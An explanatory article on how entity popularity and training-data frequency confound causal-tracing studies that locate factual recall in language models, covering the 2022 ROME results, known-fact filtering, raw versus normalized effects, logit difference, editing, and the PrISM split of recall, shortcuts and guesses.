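# Entity popularity and training-data frequency as confounds in locating factual recall inside language models

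## Localizing factual recall, and how frequency enters the result

A language model performs factual recall when it completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" without drawing on a document or search engine. The answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside such models, try to find which parts of the network a given answer depends on. Their results matter for knowledge editing, changing one fact in a model without disturbing the rest, and for explaining how a network stores facts.

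Some facts occur thousands of times in the training text and others once or never, and a model produces the frequent ones more often and with higher probability. So a researcher who traces a few hundred facts through a network and averages the results may be measuring where recall happens, how easy those particular facts were to recall, or a mixture of the two.

### What a localization claim asserts

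Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the object as its next token. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit, and a single name can take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

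A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it up through a stack of layers. The paper that gave this literature much of its vocabulary came out in 2022. In it, Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at token position i after layer l, a running total that every layer adds to. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions (only earlier ones in a left-to-right model). The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Its first matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function damps many of them, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. The intermediate numbers are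 the MLP's neurons. After the top layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

A localization claim specifies the layers and token positions where a model recalls a fact. Meng and colleagues locate recall in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. This position makes sense for a left-to-right model because it is the first place where the whole name is available. They hypothesize that the MLPs there accumulate properties of the subject, and that attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, their main model, the effect at that token peaks at layer 15.

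That hypothesis asserts both that the answer depends on those cells while the model processes the prompt and that the weights there store the fact. One of these can be true without the other. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced and edited facts in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The layers where edits worked best only partly overlapped with the layers that tracing identified. Frequency could in principle move the peak, or only make it taller or flatter, and these would be very different findings.

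### Tracing, reading and switching off

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt. In the clean run the researcher records every hidden state and the probability of the correct answer. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors themselves, so that the name becomes useless and the answer's probability drops. The restored run repeats the corrupted one with a single change: at one position and layer, the hidden state goes back to its clean value. If the answer's probability climbs again, that one state carried enough information to revive it. With P for the probability of the correct object in each run, Meng and colleagues define

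total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The average indirect effect is the mean of the indirect effect over many facts, and a typical tracing result is a heatmap of this average over positions and layers. The heatmap's layer resolution is coarser than it appears. Restoring one MLP has little effect, so Park and Jo, who follow the 2022 procedure, restore ten neighbouring MLPs together. "Layer 15" on such a plot therefore means a window centred on layer 15.

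The raw indirect effect has a ceiling. Unless restoring a state overshoots the clean run, the effect cannot exceed the total effect, and the total effect cannot exceed P(clean). A fact to which the model gives 20% can never show an effect of 40 points. The normalized indirect effect removes this ceiling by dividing by the probability that the corruption took away:

normalized indirect effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

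A value of 0 means that the state recovered nothing, and 1 means that it recovered the full clean probability. Terminology is loose here. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the name "indirect effect" to the fraction itself, so the same two words cover two different quantities in the literature. Two invented facts show how much depends on the choice:

| | P(clean) | P(corrupted) | P(restored) | Indirect effect | Normalized |
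|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fact B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

For both facts, restoring the state recovers half of what was lost, but the raw measure makes the state look five times as important for fact A.

Researchers vary both the intervention and the measure of its effect. *Factual Access States* corrupts the input with mask tokens instead of noise, because its models are trained with mask tokens. Activation patching, the broader family that includes causal tracing, can also move a state between two prompts. Lincroft and colleagues move one from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures the raw score (the logit) of the true object minus that of a wrong one, such as Virginia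 against Milan for the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". This difference is not capped at 1, but it still depends on how strongly the model favors the true object.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, changes nothing inside the model. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and decodes it as if it were the final one:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] · W

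where W is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before it. (Some papers leave the rescaling out of the formula; *LLM Microscope* (2025) multiplies the bare state by the matrix.) The calculation amounts to assuming that all the remaining layers add zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed how badly that can go. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, in more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often just the input token again. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens favoured certain vocabulary items over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, on a measure where the final outputs of the smallest and largest models they compared in another family differed by 0.0068 bits.

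Their repair, the tuned lens, adds a small correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b, with the model frozen, to bring the lens's reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true answer, training does not reward the lens for learning facts of its own.

Both lenses show what information a state contains, but later layers may overwrite that information or never use it, as Lincroft and colleagues stress. Frequency can also affect the layer at which an answer surfaces. Belrose and colleagues found that predictions tend to settle in later layers for examples that take many training steps to learn. If rare facts are slow to learn, the depth at which an answer surfaces may partly reflect how hard the fact was to learn. The untuned lens also favours some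 vocabulary items, and if these include the answers to popular questions, those answers will seem to surface early for reasons unrelated to recall.

The remaining approach is to switch parts of the network off or on. A researcher can set one neuron to zero and see whether the answer suffers, or force it to a high value and see whether the model begins to produce facts about some entity. Park and Jo did the coarser version with whole MLPs. At the last subject token they replaced the output of ten neighbouring MLPs with zeros and recorded

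log P(clean) − log P(knockout)

On this logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so the measure behaves more like the normalized effect than the raw one. Switching off a state tests whether it is necessary for the answer, whereas tracing restores a state to test whether it is sufficient. If a network holds two copies of a fact, either copy may be sufficient and neither necessary.

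### Frequency, popularity and confidence

Papers on rare facts often conflate three quantities. Training frequency is a count over the training text, and any triple has at least three such counts: how often the subject occurs, how often the object occurs, and how often they occur together. For the fact that a certain hamlet is in Ireland, the object count is very large, the subject count may be a dozen, and the co-occurrence count cannot exceed the subject count. Counting is difficult because it requires matching names to entities across billions of tokens, and for many models the training text is not public.

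Popularity is a substitute for training-data frequency that is easier to measure. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views and built the PopQA dataset around them, because existing question sets were full of famous subjects. They drew triples of 16 relation types from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and turned each into a question with a fixed template, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" This produced about 14,300 English questions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PopQA* lists page views for both the subject and the object, but most analyses use the subject's as the popularity score, because the subject is what appears in the question.

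PopQA is not a random slice of Wikidata. A plain random draw would have consisted almost entirely of obscure entities, so Mallen and colleagues gave popular ones a better chance. They kept a triple only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

where R is a random number between 0 and 1 and f is the frequency of the subject's names in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. They also stopped drawing from a relation once it had 2,000 triples. The right-hand side of the rule is always above zero, so a subject whose names never turn up in the sample cannot get in. The "rare" end of PopQA is therefore rare by Wikipedia's standards, and the truly unmentioned entities are missing.

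Accuracy rises with the popularity score. The correlation between log popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the small GPT-Neo-1.3B. Newer models also do better on popular entities. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the most popular 15% of 11,600 PopQA questions with the least popular 15%. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.536 on the popular questions and 0.051 on the rare ones, while the 1B model scored 0.099 and 0.010.

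Another measure of popularity is the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) split entities into three groups, with cutoffs at 20 and 50 statements, prompted models for all the facts they could give about each entity, and measured the share of reference facts the models produced. GPT-5.4 produced 34% in both the low and middle groups and 47% in the top group. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% in all three. Every entity in the low group had at least ten statements and a Wikipedia article of some length, so the group is only a mild test of obscurity.

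Page views measure how often people read about an entity, and Wikidata statement counts measure how much editors have recorded about it. Neither measures how often the entity appears in training text, and how well page views approximate that frequency is an empirical question. Both also describe the entity as a whole rather than a particular fact about it. PopQA's subject score is the same for every question about a person, whether it asks for her occupation, which half the articles about her may mention, or her mother's name, which perhaps one article mentions.

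Confidence is a property of the model. Tracing studies normally measure it as P(clean), the probability the model assigns to the correct object when the prompt is uncorrupted. It varies between models and between wordings of the same question, and it can be high for an obscure fact or low for a famous one.

### How frequency becomes a confound

A confound is a variable that influences both the groups under comparison and the outcome, so that the groups would differ even if the grouping itself had no effect. Suppose a researcher traces capitals and composers separately and finds a taller peak for capitals. The two relations may work differently inside the network. But capitals of countries are also among the most written-about facts there are, and that could be enough. The chain runs like this:

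training frequency → strength of storage → confidence and correctness → measured effect

The mechanism that the researcher wants to find also affects the measured effect directly, and the measurement alone cannot separate the two influences. Popularity is outside this causal chain but related to it, because public interest in an entity produces both page views and text. Which variable to hold constant depends on the question. A researcher asking whether rare facts are stored elsewhere in the network would study the effect of frequency while holding confidence constant.

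Frequency affects the result in three ways, the first of which is through the choice of facts. Causal tracing disrupts a correct answer and then restores it, so researchers usually apply a known-fact filter, keeping only the facts the model already gets right. Figures from Mallen and colleagues give a sense of how far this tilts the sample toward popular entities. Their 4,000 least popular questions make up 28% of PopQA. GPT-3 davinci-003 answered 19% of those correctly, about 760, against roughly 35% of the whole set, about 5,000. After a known-fact filter, the least popular questions would therefore make up about 15% of the sample. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* requires a sufficient margin between the clean and noisy runs, which is close to filtering on confidence itself. As Park and Jo note, the filter depends on each model's own answers, so two models end up with different sets of facts.

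Frequency also affects the result through the weight each fact gets in an average. In the invented example above, fact A contributes five times as much as fact B to a mean of raw effects. If A peaks at layer 15 and B at layer 25, the heatmap will show a bright spot at 15 and a faint one at 25 that most readers would take for noise. Normalizing weights both facts equally, but it can inflate the effect when the clean and corrupted probabilities are close. A fact with a clean probability of 0.05, a corrupted one of 0.04 and a restored one of 0.06 gets a recovery of 200%. Park and Jo therefore leave out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compare models at equal confidence. This is sensible, but it selects facts by confidence and so brings back some of the selection bias.

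Last, frequency can affect how the model reaches its answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the birthplace, or it may be relying on the Swedish-sounding name. Either way the answer is correct and passes a known-fact filter, yet Saynova and colleagues got different tracing results for recall, name-based shortcuts and guesses. PopQA also shows signs of shortcuts. Accuracy on its questions about an entity's country was high and showed no trend with popularity, which Mallen and colleagues attributed to surface clues. Shortcuts should account for a larger share of the correct answers about obscure people, because the model has had little text about them to learn from. A difference in location between famous and obscure subjects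 could therefore be real but reflect the difference between recalling and guessing, not where rare facts are stored. Normalizing does not help, because the fraction only compares a fact with itself and does not show how the model reached the answer.

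## The 2022 causal tracing study and its sample of known facts

The facts in the 2022 study came from CounterFact, a collection of statements that Meng and colleagues compiled to test knowledge edits. Before tracing, they tested which of these facts GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, could recall. They gave it the opening of each statement and generated a continuation greedily, taking the most probable token at each step. A fact counted as known if the continuation named the correct object before any other capitalized word. The tracing prompt was all the text before the object, including any words the model had added.

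Saynova and colleagues count 1,209 facts in the known set and treat all of them as the basis of the 2022 result. The published averages cover only 1,000 texts, which Meng and colleagues drew at random from the known facts. The difference matters little here because a random sample keeps any bias in the full set.

### What the traces showed

On the undisturbed prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%. The average can be this low for facts the model supposedly knows because greedy decoding only requires the correct token to be more probable than each of the tens of thousands of others. The sample therefore mixes confident answers with ones where the correct token only narrowly ranked first. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the average probability to 8.47% over ten random draws. The paper reports the difference, called the average total effect, as 18.6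 percentage points. The noise had to be strong, because at one standard deviation instead of three, the difference was too small for the effects of single states to stand out.

Meng and colleagues restored hidden states one at a time, but restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers, from four below the centre to five above it.

| What the restored run puts back | Where | Average rise in the answer's probability |
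|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8 points |

The last row is calculated by subtracting from the restored probability of 16.5% in the paper's appendix. The same appendix gives 15.0% for the hidden state at layer 15, a rise of only 6.5 points, which does not match the 8.7 points in the main text.

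The claim that middle-layer MLPs are "decisive" applies to the subject token, where they contribute four times as much as attention. Attention at the end of the prompt has a larger effect than the MLPs at the subject. The researchers expected strong effects just before the answer, but the peak at the last subject token was a new finding, so they tested it with a further intervention. They restored a clean hidden state at that token while freezing its MLPs in their corrupted condition. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between layers. A clean state in a low layer evidently needs the middle MLPs to help produce the correct answer, which supports the view that these MLPs are essential to recall.

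Averages by layer hide much of the variation between facts. When the best window of ten MLPs is chosen separately for each fact, the restored probability averages 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. At the single best window for all facts, it averages 15.0%. Part of the difference is luck, because the highest of several hundred cells will often be one that noise happened to raise. But the individual traces also differ visibly. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token is "Windows", and for Madame de Montesson the title "Madame" seems to determine the model's prediction of where she died. In what Meng and colleagues call a typical low-confidence trace, no window of MLPs inside the subject's name is decisive, and the model's answer that the person plays the piano appears to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt. If low-confidence facts usually look like this, the peak in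 the average comes mostly from the confident ones.

The study found similar patterns in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the peak layers differed. For GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), it reused GPT-2 XL's prompts and dropped those on which the larger model would have given a different answer. These traces show that the pattern carries over to other networks, but they cannot show that it carries over to rarer facts, because every fact had passed GPT-2 XL's filter. The sample therefore excluded anything that only a 20-billion-parameter model has learned.

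### Which facts pass the filter

A known-fact filter skews the sample towards popular subjects, and newer data illustrate how large that skew can be. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 questions about people, each requesting a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They avoided relations such as citizenship, where the form of a name often gives the answer away. The model answered 3,506 questions correctly. When they divided the subjects into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views, the model answered 5% of questions correctly in the lowest bin and 52% in the highest.

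Suppose the two bins are equally large, with 100 questions each. A known-fact filter keeps 5 obscure questions and 52 popular ones, so popular subjects make up

52 / (52 + 5) = 91%

of the survivors from these bins, up from half before filtering. This is a far stronger tilt than the PopQA figures for GPT-3 imply.

Cheang and colleagues do not give the bin sizes, and their totals do not show whether the bins were equal. Overall accuracy was 28.5%, so equal bins would require a plausible accuracy of about 29% in the middle bin. But wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject made up 1% of the lowest bin and 14% of the highest, and equal bins would require 19% in the middle, which is odd for a category that supposedly grows with popularity. The conclusion does not depend on equal bins, however. If the top bin held only a fifth as many questions as the bottom one, popular subjects would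 still account for about two thirds of the surviving questions.

The 5% and 52% are also plain accuracy rates. Cheang and colleagues measured how much answers depend on the subject by blocking attention to its tokens, but they used this measurement only to sort the wrong answers. They counted every right answer as a "factual association", even one the model guessed from a surname.

The 91% figure can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2 XL, because CounterFact includes relations that are easier to guess, which should let more obscure subjects through the filter. Saynova and colleagues later audited the 1,209 known facts and found that 816 of them, about two thirds, had subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views in 2019. Working out how much of that majority the filter created would require page-view counts for the facts that GPT-2 XL failed. The confidence intervals that Meng and colleagues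 plot around their averages don't help either, because they measure only the uncertainty from sampling 1,000 known facts and don't account for the unknown facts.

### Raw and normalized averages

The rare facts that pass the filter then count for less in a raw average. This can be illustrated with two invented facts and two sites, the last subject token in the middle layers and the last prompt token in the late layers.

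| | P(clean) | P(corrupted) | P(restored), middle site | P(restored), late site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular fact | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Rare fact | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The popular fact depends mainly on the middle site and the rare one mainly on the late site. The total effect is 0.80 for the popular fact and 0.15 for the rare one, which leads to these indirect effects:

| | Raw, middle | Raw, late | Normalized, middle | Normalized, late |
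|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular fact | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rare fact | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.315 | 0.160 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The middle site matters about twice as much as the late one on the raw means, but the late site is slightly ahead on the normalized means. This difference comes only from how much weight each fact gets, since both halves of the table describe the same network. Real samples can be more lopsided than the one in the table. For the prompt about the Space Needle's location, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 with the subject intact and 0.001 with noise added to it. One such fact can contribute as much to a raw average as ten facts with a total effect of 0.09 each.

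Normalizing the 2022 results properly requires the probabilities for each fact, not just the published averages. Dividing those averages would suggest that the hidden state at layer 15 recovers 8.7 / 18.6, or 47%, of the lost probability, and the MLPs 35%. However, this ratio equals the mean of the individual fractions weighted by each fact's total effect, so confident facts still dominate. In the invented example, the same shortcut gives 0.66 for the middle site and 0.34 for the late one, and the rare fact again has almost no influence.

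Normalization also does nothing about selection. Mix the same two facts in the proportions of the LLaMA estimate, 91 popular to 9 rare, and the normalized means come to 0.70 for the middle site and 0.30 for the late one. Each fact now has an equal vote, but hardly any of the voters are rare. Only results for each popularity stratum would reveal that the two kinds of fact depend on different sites. (Even the balanced means of 0.475 and 0.525 suggest two sites of equal importance, which is true of neither fact.)

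The fraction is also unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small. With a total effect of 0.01, an error of 0.005 in the restored probability changes the fraction by 0.5, and errors of that size can easily occur because random noise produces the corrupted run. For 22 of the 1,209 known facts, Saynova and colleagues found that corrupting the subject made the answer more likely. The total effect was therefore negative, and ordinary division would make a helpful state look harmful. To avoid this, they divide by the absolute value of the total effect, and they cap the result at −1 and 1.

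The cap keeps a single fact from dominating the average, but it does not make noisy fractions accurate. When a fact's total effect is tiny, its fraction can still fall anywhere between the limits.

Some evidence indicates that the choice matters outside invented tables. When Saynova and colleagues traced a deliberate mixture of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses, normalizing weakened the peak at the last subject token. They suggest comparing the raw and normalized maps as a diagnostic. The two should look much alike in a uniform sample, so a visible difference is a sign that the sample contains different kinds of prediction. The comparison takes little extra work and needs no popularity data.

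### Probability against logit difference

Both averages so far measure a state's effect by the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against this and recommend the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower,

logit difference = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = log [P(Paris) / P(Rome)]

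They normalize it by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, as with probabilities.

To compare the measures, they built 145 pairs of prompts from the 2022 data. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these was 49.0%, so this sample is less strictly selected than the known facts. They restored five MLPs at a time, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens. They did this once using noise as the corruption and once replacing the original subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

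| Ratio of last to middle subject tokens | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token stands out under both kinds of corruption when the effect is measured by probability. With logit difference, its lead is small when the subject is replaced and disappears when noise is added. The layer profile also depends on the kind of corruption. Noise produces a peak near layer 16 that is barely visible when the subject is replaced, and across window sizes the noise peaks were two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any that arose in training, but they do not call the noise results illusory.

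Under the original settings, which corrupt the input with noise and measure the effect on probability, restoring several MLPs together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers respectively. The layers may reinforce one another, or a block of clean layers may keep corrupted information out. When MLPs are restored one at a time, the peak at layer 15 is fairly weak.

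Their main argument against probability is that it cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, a component that works against that answer can lower it by at most 0.03, and an analyst will probably miss the component. In a task about names rather than facts, an attention head was missed for this reason when measured by probability but found when measured by logit difference. Logit difference also has the advantage of being unaffected by any component that raises all plausible answers equally.

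Their comparison does not consider popularity, but measuring effects in probability can understate them for rare facts. When a model chooses between two answers, raising the logit difference from −4.6 to −2.3 lifts the right answer's probability from 1% to 9%, a gain of 8 points. An equal step from −2.3 to 0 lifts it from 9% to 50%, a gain of 41 points. Dividing by the total effect does not correct this nonlinearity, because it also distorts comparisons between sites within a single fact. A site that supplies the last part of the logit increase is credited with a larger effect than one that supplies the first part.

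Logit difference removes that distortion, so it seems better for comparing popular and rare facts. It still requires a wrong answer for comparison, and whether that answer is famous or obscure may affect the result. It also doesn't change the sample, so a study that traces only known facts produces results about known facts, whichever measure it uses.

### Why editing is a separate objection

Meng and colleagues also used editing to support their storage claim. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing there should work best. They rewrote single facts by changing one matrix in a middle-layer MLP, a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). On a standard set of 10,000 test questions, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded.

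In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that assumption fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each with a window of five MLPs, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. For many of the facts, the tracing peak lay outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit, but the edits still succeeded. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger (correlation −0.13).

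The researchers also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They still think that tracing shows where a representation carries factual information while the model reads a prompt. But they consider where to intervene in the weights a different question, since an edit at one layer can apparently override what several others have accumulated.

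This objection would hold even if every fact were equally famous, because an answer can depend on a state without the weights there being the place to change the fact. The frequency problem is separate and concerns which facts have answers that depend on that state. Raw averaging cannot explain the result either, because Hase and colleagues used the fraction of lost probability that each state restored, and the unscaled measures led to the same conclusion. A frequency-balanced sample could correct the tracing map without giving an editor a reason to prefer the layer at its peak.

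## PrISM: separating recalled facts from guesses and name-based shortcuts

A correct answer passes a known-fact filter even if the model only inferred it from a name, as it might infer Sweden from "Astrid Lindgren". The wording of a prompt can also suggest an answer. In an example from Saynova and colleagues, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London follows those words so often in its training text.

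PrISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior) is a method for building test sets that separate three ways a model can arrive at a factual answer. In exact recall, the model has memorized the whole triple and retrieves it. In a shortcut, called heuristics recall, it relies on a cue in the name or the wording. In a guess, it produces an answer of the right kind, such as a city for a birthplace, but has no stable preference for that answer. A fourth set, of ordinary text where the next word is not a fact, serves as a baseline. Every model needs its own sets because one model may recall a fact that another can only guess.

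### The three tests

The first test is whether the model is completing a fact. The prompt must give a subject and a relation, and the predicted token must be of a valid type, which rules out words like "the" and "with". The prompts cover seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of founding, and "capital of". Their wording comes from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased templates, and the real subjects come from LAMA, an older set of triples for testing what language models know.

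PrISM next checks whether predictions are stable across paraphrases. A prediction counts as confident if it appears among the model's top three tokens for at least five wordings of the question. It counts as a guess if it appears for only one wording, and predictions that appear for two to four go into neither set. This measure of confidence differs from the clean probability that tracing studies use. It is also stricter for relations with fewer templates. Place of birth has five, so the answer must appear for all of them, while country of origin has sixteen, several of which differ only by a comma or a "that was". Saynova and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and expect small changes to make little difference.

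The third test is whether the prediction rests on a surface cue, and three automatic filters look for one:

- The overlap filter flags a prediction that repeats part of the subject, as in "San Salcos, the capital of Sal".
- The name filter prompts the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:" (or city) and flags the prediction if it is among the top ten completions.
- The prompt filter replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and flags the prediction if it is still among the top ten.

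Since these filters miss some cues, Saynova and colleagues also use Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate whether the model could have memorized the fact, with a threshold of 1,000. Their appendix describes the score as an average rate, so this probably means 1,000 views a month, the unit used for PopQA, and not 1,000 in the whole year. Page views help define both sets of real subjects:

| | Subject | Stable across wordings | Surface cue | Correct answer |
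|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real, above 1,000 views | Yes | None detected | Required |
| Shortcut | Invented | Yes | One type detected | None exists |
| Guess | Real, below 1,000 views | No | Not checked | Not required |

The subjects in the shortcut set, such as "Hirashima Hideyoshi" and "Balo Windhair", come from an online name generator. The researchers removed any name that matched a Wikidata entry, so that the model could not have memorized facts about them. The ordinary text consists of Wikipedia sentences cut off before a word that is neither capitalized nor a number.

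The resulting sets vary greatly in how many separate facts they contain. In each cell, the first number is the number of prompts and the number in brackets is the number of facts.

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |
| Shortcut | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
| Guess | 3,282 (3,181) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
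| Ordinary text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For GPT-2 XL, the recall set has about seven wordings of each fact, while the guess set has almost as many facts as prompts.

### The audit of the 1,209 known facts

Saynova and colleagues applied the filters and the page-view threshold to the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL knew in the original tracing study. They flagged 510 as possible shortcuts, 335 because of the prompt's wording, 155 because of a person's name and 20 because of both. "MacApp, a product created by Apple" is an example of a wording cue, and "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of Italy" of a name cue. Separately, they found 365 facts with subjects below 1,000 page views, which they consider unlikely to have been memorized. The two groups overlap:

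| Page views | Cue detected | No cue detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

(The remaining 28 facts have no score.) That leaves 478 candidates for exact recall, or 40% of the sample.

The real number could be lower, since CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so the audit could not include the paraphrase test and some of the 478 may be guesses. It could also be higher, because the filters only establish that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. GPT-2 XL may well have memorized that Apple made MacApp, even though "Apple" is also a common ending for "a product created by". The table gives some reason to think this happens often. The filters flagged 47% of the obscure subjects and 41% of the popular ones, a gap small enough to be chance. If the flags reliably picked out answers that the model had not memorized,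 the gap should be much larger.

The name filter is especially hard to interpret because it flagged so many facts that it does little to identify which ones the model recalled. By the audit's own counts, it flagged 175 of the 205 facts about people to which it could be applied, or 85%. The published figure is 92.5%, which those counts do not support.

The evidence for the prompt filter is better. When the filter had flagged a prompt, adding noise to the subject's name removed a smaller share of the answer's probability (rank correlation −0.41). Some prompts reveal the answer even without the subject, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice", which the model completes with "hockey". Eight of the known facts contain the word "not" and so have the wrong answer marked as correct, as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the French". The original study caused this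 problem by letting the model extend a prompt before naming the object.

### Tracing each scenario separately

Saynova and colleagues then traced 1,000 prompts from each set using the original study's settings and normalized the effects. The resulting maps differ in shape as well as height.

Exact recall shows a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token and only a small peak in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. For guesses, the late layers at the last token are decisive. For shortcuts, no position is decisive, although the last subject token matters more than it does in ordinary text. In ordinary text, the late layers at the last token again matter most, and the MLPs at the last subject token have no critical role. Tests on Llama 2 7B and 13B led to the same conclusions.

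The exact-recall map supports the original hypothesis, perhaps more clearly than the 2022 average did. The map for ordinary text also fits, because the supposed store of facts has little effect when no fact is needed. The flat map for shortcuts is harder to interpret. Causal tracing corrupts the subject, so it can only find states that carry information about the subject. If GPT-2 XL predicts that Balo Windhair is a citizen of Canada because of the words "has a citizenship of", corrupting the name barely lowers the probability of that answer, which leaves little for any state to restore. The normalized effect is then a noisy ratio of two small numbers. When the researchers separated shortcuts by type, the last token of the prompt mattered more, relative to the last subject token, for wording cues than for name cues, as one would expect.

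They also traced a mixture of 330 recalled, 340 shortcut and 330 guessed cases. The average largely reproduced the 2022 pattern, in which the middle MLPs at the last subject token are the decisive site. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that the model recalls its answers there, although the shortcut and guessed cases, 67% of the sample, do not support this conclusion on their own.

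Saynova and colleagues suggest that the recalled cases may dominate because the model is more confident in them. That explains a raw average, but the pattern also appears in the normalized one, where a confident case carries no extra weight. Another explanation is that recall concentrates its effect at one site. Suppose the middle site restores 45% of the lost probability for recalled facts and 10% for both other kinds, while the late site restores 5% for recall, 10% for shortcuts and 30% for guesses. The mixture then averages

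middle site: 0.33 × 0.45 + 0.34 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.22

late site: 0.33 × 0.05 + 0.34 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.15

These percentages are invented, but they show that a third of the cases can determine where the average peaks even when every case is weighted equally.

The mixture differs from the 2022 sample, which kept only correct answers. A third of the mixture concerns people, towns and companies that don't exist, and another third consists of guesses that need not be correct. All six guesses that the researchers print as examples differ from the reference answer. For instance, GPT-2 XL completes "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", when the reference is Berlin. Saynova and colleagues say they do not offer the mixture as proof that earlier results came from mixed samples. The mixture shows that an average can hide a mixed sample, and the audit makes it plausible that the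 2022 average did.

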